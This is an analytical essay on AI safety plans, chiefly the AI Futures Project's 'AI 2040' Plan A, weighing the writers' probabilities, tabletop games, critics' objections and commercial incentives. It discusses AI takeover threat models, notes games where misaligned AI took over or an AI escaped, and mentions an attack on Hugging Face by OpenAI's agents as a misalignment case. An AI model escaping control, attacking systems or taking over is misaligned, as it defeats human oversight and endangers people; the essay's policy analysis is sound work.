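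The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. No company got more than a D for existential safety, a category that includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling very capable AI. These experts found the plans inadequate, but their grades don't show that the companies expected too much from their plans.

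### Optimism or commercial incentive

AI companies have a financial reason to sound hopeful. If a company says it can't make its products safe, investors and customers may leave and regulators may restrict it. Similar incentives can lead to deliberate misrepresentation in large construction projects, and they could also explain much of what happened with AI companies' safety plans, even if no one was sincerely overoptimistic.

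Incentives explain OpenAI's record particularly well. The Superalignment team needed computing power that the company could have used for products, and reportedly didn't get it. The automated research intern, which helps OpenAI build better products, arrived on time. If ordinary optimism were the cause, both targets would have slipped. Still, this compares only two projects, and aligning superintelligence is far harder than automating well-defined research tasks.

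The companies reject the idea that money decides everything. In his reply to Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made mistakes but argued that its costly safety measures far outweighed them. His examples included Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, and its strong filters against biological weapons. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He thinks this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

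This strategy makes the two explanations hard to separate, because a company that only wanted profit would also try to stay at the frontier. Cases where safety and profit conflict are the most informative. Anthropic's delay is evidence that it will give up some profit for safety, but it also weakened its promise to stop, which suggests a limit to how much it will give up.

Some critics think the optimism is sincere but poorly supported. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Amodei's central point is that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so nobody should treat it as a matter of fixed odds. That is true, but readers who don't make those choices still need to know how likely developers and governments are to choose well.

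Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much those choices can achieve. As Lifland reads the essay, Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years of slower development, and therefore an international agreement, even if AI helps with safety research. Lifland's organisation wrote the rival plan *AI 2040*, so he isn't a neutral judge. He also did not have Anthropic's private data.

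As with construction projects, comparing private forecasts with public ones would help to distinguish sincere optimism from optimism shaped by incentives. A company could ask its safety researchers each year for the probability that its current plan will work, and give their answers to an outside evaluator to publish later.

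## Theory-of-victory arguments and positive AI scenarios

The term "theory of victory" comes from military strategy and means an end state and a strategy to reach it. Some people in AI governance have borrowed it because work in their field is mostly about outcomes to avoid, such as terrorists misusing AI or people losing control of it. They want planners to choose an outcome to aim for as well. *AI 2040* is probably the most detailed attempt to do this so far. It is also a useful test case because its writers, unlike the AI companies, have published rough probabilities for their plan.

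### Naming the end state

Supporters of this approach say that victory requires making the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible, because even a small yearly risk adds up. They suggest that the expected time until failure should be hundreds or thousands of years. A yearly risk of one in 500 would meet that standard but still mean an 18% chance of catastrophe within a century. Victory also requires that people remain free to choose what kind of future they want, so a permanent world dictatorship wouldn't count even if it were safe.

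The strategy must be plausible. It must also tell people what to do, so hoping that AI progress hits an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify. And it should still work if AI advances faster than expected or alignment turns out to be harder, which may mean having different plans for different circumstances. Three candidates get the most attention:

| End state | How to get there | Main difficulty |
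|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds AI above a certain level | An international moratorium, enforced by controlling access to computing power | It needs unprecedented cooperation, and countries have strong reasons to cheat |
| One well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with AI, keeps everyone safe | One developer gets there first, or several agree to build it together | A mistake in its design could be permanent |
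| Defensive uses of AI stay ahead of harmful ones | Developers coordinate to build the defensive uses first | Companies lack the incentive, and it is hard to predict which uses will help attackers |

Supporters cite persuading every major AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily as an example of an implausible strategy. Yet they count a moratorium as plausible, although no comparable agreement has ever existed. Their test sorts strategies into plausible and implausible without assigning probabilities, so a funder can't use it to decide how to divide money between the strategies that pass.

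The argument for naming a goal anyway is that it simplifies planning. A beginner at chess, for example, can learn one arrangement of pieces and use it in most games instead of learning to avoid every opening trap. Trying to agree on a goal may also reveal that two groups are working against each other. If one wants a moratorium and the other wants a single country to race ahead and then enforce safety, each group's success makes the other's plan harder to carry out. The chess comparison has a weakness, though, because a moratorium works only if rivals cooperate, whereas a chess player can usually set up those pieces whatever the opponent does.

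People proposed similar end states for nuclear weapons. Albert Einstein called for a world government. Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to make other countries disarm, by war if necessary. Neither happened, and the world has so far avoided nuclear war anyway, although a situation that depends on mutual deterrence is far from secure. This is a single case, but it suggests that a list of end states may leave out what actually happens.

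### Writing the story to find the missing step

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) proposes a more demanding test of plausibility. Anyone who recommends a policy should try to write a concrete, believable story in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many AI policies would fail this test. For example, "beat China to AGI" doesn't specify what the winner would do in the year before China caught up. A law making AI companies liable for harm might prevent some risky releases, but it offers little help to a company that has a Chinese rival two months behind and suspects its own best model is misaligned.

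Writers should also check whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests. Countries that sign an AI treaty would otherwise be racing, so they will probably look for ways to break it. A reader of the essay objected that leaders don't always follow their countries' interests, and that a public insult could change American policy even if the country's incentives stayed the same. If so, writers who use this check will sometimes reject stories that could happen and accept ones that couldn't.

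The group's best example comes from its own work on the scenario that became *AI 2040*. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could code better than any human. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, and much of that technology didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed what they recommended governments do now.

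Finding a missing step improves a plan, but it should often lower the estimate of success too. Suppose a deal has a 50% chance of holding if the checking technology exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Writers who overlook that it might not exist will say 50%. Suppose they then add a crash programme to develop it, which has a 40% chance of being funded and working. The deal now has a 26% chance of holding, well above the 10% without the programme but only about half the writers' first estimate. If they assume the programme will succeed because it is in the scenario, they will still say 50%.

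The AI Futures Project accepts that passing the test isn't enough. It compares a scenario to the blueprint that a construction firm submits with its bid. The client should ask for a blueprint to help weed out unrealistic bids, but a firm doesn't deserve the contract just because it has one. The group also warns that writers may become more confident while still confused about parts they glossed over. In a footnote, it adds that the simulation heuristic may lead writers to overestimate the chance of their own scenario. It still thinks that writing scenarios reduces confusion more than arguing in the abstract. That may be true, but the essay only gives examples and doesn't compare the two methods.

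Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. He thinks it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that the detail can create "a false sense of coherence". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that coherence is very difficult, because ideas the scenario's writers liked often turned out, once written up, to conflict with another part of the story. The missing checking technology supports this reply. But Krier's worry remains, because a perfectly coherent story can still have a 1% chance of happening.

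### Which parts of AI 2040 are predictions

The scenario that the group recommends in *AI 2040* is called Plan A. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US election. In 2029 the new president proposes a slowdown and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, let in each other's inspectors and pause the training of new models. Training resumes in 2030 under four principles:

- AI advances slowly enough for regulators to be highly confident that it is safe.
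- Companies publish almost all their AI research.
- Many companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
- Progress stays reversible, because the rival power can destroy new data centres if the deal collapses.

To make that last threat credible without requiring attacks on either homeland, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035 and development pauses again. In 2040, with alignment apparently solved, people begin handing control to AI.

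In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes it as a wish list. Kokotajlo was more exact when he told 80,000 Hours that the main recommendations are what the team thinks people should do, and that everything else is by default a prediction of what would happen if they did. The recommendations are addressed to American policymakers, so America chooses well in the story because the writers decided it would, and those choices aren't evidence of what America will do.

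| Part of the story | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|
| Without intervention, AI research is fully automated in 2030 | A forecast that the lead writer, Thomas Larsen, gave roughly even odds of being early enough when the project began |
| The United States offers China a slowdown that both can verify | A recommendation |
| China accepts | A prediction of how China would respond |
| The economy grows by about 50% in 2032 | A prediction from the team's economic model |
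| Americans receive far larger payments from AI profits than foreigners do | A prediction that the team finds unfair |

A reader could easily mistake the payments in the last row for what the team wants. In the scenario, each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032, while people abroad receive an average of $1,200. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would want foreigners to receive more, and eventually an equal share. The team wrote a smaller figure because it thought America would realistically give that much.

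Richard Ngo, who critiqued drafts of the plan for the team, calls it an "optimistic forecast" and says readers can't easily distinguish what to aim for from what the team included for realism. Kokotajlo admits that this could have been clearer, and the team has published a separate list of its assumptions. The list is useful, but most people who hear about the plan won't read it. It would help more to label each event in the story as something to aim for or something included for realism.

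Even the ending isn't clearly something people want. By then, humans could no longer shut down the AI systems if they changed their minds, so the plan seems to fail the requirement that victory keep humanity's options open. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, so would the team. The 2040 handover is therefore partly a compromise with what the writers thought was achievable. A group that makes such a concession can still overestimate its chances, because giving up part of what it wants makes the rest look realistic.

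### The writers' own probabilities

Estimates for Plan A in *AI 2040* show roughly what the AI Futures Project meant by "plausible enough to aim for". 80,000 Hours reports that the writers gave "Plan A (or something like it)" a 5–20% chance of happening. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives 3–15%, citing the team's supplement comparing its plans. The first range may be higher because its wording includes looser deals, or because the team keeps revising its website. Either way, the writers think Plan A probably won't happen.

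It might also fail if it does happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even under Plan A. And avoiding catastrophe isn't the same as reaching the future the plan describes. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future if governments try it from early 2029. Multiplying the chance that the plan happens by the chance that it then goes well gives these results:

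| Chance that Plan A happens | It happens and avoids total catastrophe | It happens and leads to a great future |
|---|---|---|
| 3–15% | 3–13% | 1–6% |
| 5–20% | 4–17% | 2–8% |

These figures are rough because they combine estimates from different people, who may have meant slightly different things by Plan A. Even so, they show that the estimates depend heavily on how success is defined. The scenario describes the great future, so the last column is the one for readers to compare with their own impression after finishing it.

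The team also estimated the odds for its other plans. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra time on safety. In Plan C, the leading company gives up some of its lead to do safety work, and Plan C+ adds domestic regulation. In Plan D, companies race at nearly full speed. Five of the writers estimated the odds of each plan happening. Lifland made the other estimates, which assume that somebody tries the plan.

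| Plan | Chance that it happens | No AI takeover | Great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: burn the lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D: race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

The five writers most want Plan A but consider it one of the least likely, and all of them think Plan D is the most likely. Strong desirability bias would look different. Their low estimates for Plan A could still be too high. If its true chance is 1%, for example, an estimate of 10% is ten times too high.

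The table also shows why a donor shouldn't consider only Plan A. At the midpoint of each range, the five plans together imply about a 35% chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and only about 6 points of that come from Plan A. Plan D contributes about 9 points because it is much more likely to happen. Someone who could make a race slightly safer might therefore do as much good as someone working on a treaty.

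Plan A can still be worth pushing for. By Lifland's figures, shifting one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 points, while shifting it to Plan C+ (domestic regulation) raises it by 0.20. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore better than campaigning for domestic regulation if the same effort can shift at least 43% as much probability.

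The writers disagree greatly about how large this gain is, though they can still recommend the same plan. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the world a 55% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan D, while Kokotajlo gives it 10%. Hamamoto reports that the writers' individual estimates for Plan A all fall between 70% and 81%. Plan A would therefore improve the chance of avoiding takeover by 15 to 26 percentage points in Greenblatt's view, and by 60 to 71 in Kokotajlo's.

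The writers agree much more about their own plan than about the race. This may be because Plan A would work about equally well on any of their views about alignment, or because a year spent working on one scenario brought their estimates together. We could tell these explanations apart more easily if each writer had recorded a private estimate before the project began.

### Games that begin with a deal

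The team has also tested its ideas in about 100 tabletop games, in which players play governments, AI companies and AI systems. In most of them, the players start a few months before AI can automate AI research and act as they think their character would. These games usually end with a race and superintelligent AI. In about ten others, the organisers tell the players at the start that the United States and China have informally agreed to try something like Plan A.

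Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the second kind went much better on average, though he also recalled bad endings. In roughly two games, governments restricted computing power without making research transparent. Alignment research made little progress, and after a new administration lifted the limits, misaligned AI took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

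The organisers supply the deal, so these games are evidence about whether it would succeed if it happened, not about whether it would happen. Even that evidence is weak, since a true failure rate of only 15% would produce three or more bad endings in ten games about 18% of the time. In many of the team's games, the person playing the AI also decides whether it is aligned, so those games can show how governments might behave if alignment works, but not how likely it is to work.

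The other games offer weak evidence about whether governments would carry out such a plan. In three or four of them (roughly one game in 25), an AI escaped, and governments shut down most data centres and then began to rebuild under international control, much as in Plan A. This isn't an independent estimate, because the games start later than the scenario's deal and the players are imagining how leaders would react. But these players had no instruction to cooperate, so their games are more relevant to the chance of a deal than the ten in which players were told to cooperate.

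### Unlikely and still worth pursuing

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn said his first reaction to Plan A was that "too many low probability things have to go right". He had taken this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, and had missed the other explanation, that the problem is very hard and this is the best plan anyone has. A plan can be both unrealistic and the best available. Greenblatt separates his forecast from his recommendation. He thinks Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it is worthwhile, partly because a weaker version would still help.

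Other defences mix the two. To critics who say that America or China would never agree, Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude" and tells them to look for an alternative. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks a small chance isn't worth pursuing, but not to someone who only wants to know how small the chance is. He also argues that a scenario with no unlikely events would be even less likely, since surprising things happen all the time. That's true, but it doesn't make any particular surprise more probable.

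A better argument is that political limits can change quickly. In January 2020, few people would have predicted long lockdowns and trillions of dollars in government payments, but both soon followed. Kokotajlo similarly thinks people in Washington understand what is politically feasible now but are bad at predicting what will be feasible once AI has changed things. This is a good reason not to put the chance of a deal at zero, but also to expect surprises in the other direction, because a frightening accident could lead to a treaty or to a faster race. People remember the pandemic policies because they happened. To use them as evidence, we would also have to count the drastic policies that a crisis seemed to make possible but governments never adopted.

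Mowshowitz also takes it as a good sign that some critics think the plan is too slow and others think it is too fast, though a plan can attract criticism from both sides and still be wrong. Nate Soares of MIRI offers a different reason to support it. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems working on alignment together would probably settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop AI development altogether, which the team calls Plan S. For Soares, then, Plan A is useful mainly because it could lead to Plan S, so judging it only by its own chance of success would understate its value.

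### A deal that has to last eleven years

Several critics doubt particular terms of the deal. China would have to accept 20% of the world's AI computing power while the United States got 35%. Mowshowitz reports the argument that China might accept equality but never a deal that makes American superiority permanent. If that is right, he says, there may be no deal that both countries would sign. The team expects China to agree mainly because the alternative is a race that the United States, already ahead, would probably win. Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially when Canada was chosen because the United States could easily seize them.

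Governments would then have to keep the deal going from 2029 to 2040. If it had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 31% chance of lasting that long. If the yearly chance were 5%, it would have a 57% chance. According to Hamamoto, Scott Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, while the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

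These numbers are hard to reconcile with Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding takeover. If the yearly chance of collapse is 5% and a collapse leaves the world as badly off as Plan D, the overall chance of avoiding takeover would be only 68%, even if every deal that survived led to perfectly aligned AI. To reach 72%, the deal must be more durable than that or its collapse must do less harm. The team expects a collapse to do less harm than a race from the start, because researchers would have had extra years to work on alignment and each side could destroy the other's new data centres. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend heavily on an untried emergency system.

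Plan A also depends on governments settling disputes. Each country regulates its own companies, and if one country thinks another is taking too many risks, they argue, bargain and threaten until one gives way. Kokotajlo accepts that this would be messy, and considers a breakdown of the deal the second most likely way for Plan A to fail, after regulators approving a dangerous AI by mistake. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that there is no agreed procedure between arguing and destroying data centres, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". By the AI Futures Project's own test, the story needs another step here.

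The team is less hopeful about how long other agreements would last. According to Hamamoto, it prefers Plan A to Plan S mainly because even a well-run shutdown would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Plan A's deal has to last slightly longer than that. The team treats the two differently because Plan A keeps giving people some of AI's benefits, so governments have less reason to leave, and lets alignment research continue, so the world is safer if they do. But Plan S is simpler and leaves regulators less room for mistakes. Kokotajlo says evidence that such deals can last for decades would be a strong argument for something closer to Plan S.

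### If superintelligence isn't close

Many critics reject Plan A because they don't expect superintelligence by 2040, or don't think it would be so powerful. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. Someone who agrees with him should think Plan A demands enormous sacrifices for little benefit, however likely governments are to adopt it.

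Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure who is right. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and be closer to the AI 2040 team if he were confident superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. He proposes that both sides agree in advance on signs that something serious is happening, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of these signs appear. Each side could accept this because each expects events to prove it right.

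Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could enforce such a bargain, since people have often ignored warning signs they once treated as obvious. Even so, agreeing on the signs would make it harder for either side to explain away the evidence later. The bargain's main drawback is that mass unemployment might come only after AI had automated AI research, when the team thinks a deal would be much harder to make.

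James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, considers economic growth of 50% in one year close to fantasy. Mowshowitz replies that slower growth wouldn't change the main recommendations much. He is probably right about the inspections and the research rules. But the plan uses AI profits to support people who lose their jobs, so slower growth could make it less popular if those jobs disappeared anyway.

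### What has changed since July

In the scenario, the United States first makes a deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks it should instead regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because China is more likely to believe a government that has already made some sacrifices.

The original order also conflicts with his own forecast. The deal in the story begins in 2029, after his median date for the full automation of AI research, so by his estimate Plan A as written has at least an even chance of starting too late. The scenario fits better with the forecast of Larsen, whose median was 2030. When people with different forecasts write one story, a reader who checks only whether the events fit together can miss that one of the writers expects the crucial decision to come too late.

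In August, the team published tentative proposals for regulating American companies first. One would make companies reserve most of their computing power for customers. Another would bar them from using their newest models to automate AI research, perhaps until nine months after training. In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to around 10%. These proposals need only one government to act, so they probably have a better chance of adoption than a treaty. But Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding takeover is 45% with domestic regulation, compared with 72% with Plan A.

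Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governance was going better than he had expected a year or two earlier and alignment was going a bit worse. The Trump administration had been more willing to restrain AI companies than he had predicted, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a more serious case of misalignment than anything in *AI 2027*'s account of 2026. A government willing to restrain companies makes a slowdown more likely, while harder alignment makes a slowdown less likely to be enough. These changes partly cancel out, which someone with only a single overall impression of how things are going could easily miss.

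The group's forecasting record deserves some weight. In August the group estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, which is close for such an unusual forecast. But this is mainly a record of predicting AI progress. Krier complains that people assess it selectively and pay too little attention to the group's political predictions. Plan A depends on what presidents, voters and the Chinese leadership would do in a situation nobody has faced, and success in predicting AI's abilities is only weak evidence that the group can predict their behavior.

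### Measuring the effect on readers

An experiment could show whether a scenario like *AI 2040* makes readers too hopeful. Researchers could recruit people who follow AI policy but haven't read the plan, and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would read a one-page list of the plan's policies, the second would read the same policies with all the team's arguments and evidence but without the story, and the third would read the full scenario. Everyone would then estimate the chance that the United States and China sign such a deal by 2030, and the chance that it would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

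A difference between the first two groups could be reasonable, because the second has more information. A difference between the second and third would be harder to justify, because they have the same information and only the third has read it as a story. Asking for the two probabilities separately would also show which one the story affects. Readers might stay realistic about whether governments will act but become too confident that the plan would work, or the reverse.

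To find out which group is more accurate, the researchers could add questions about earlier events in the scenario, such as Congress passing an AI transparency law in 2027 and AI becoming the biggest issue in the 2028 election. If readers of the full scenario gave these events higher probabilities than the second group did, and were less accurate across a dozen such questions, that would be good evidence that the story had misled them. Researchers could score most of the answers by the end of 2028, before the story's president has to choose a plan.
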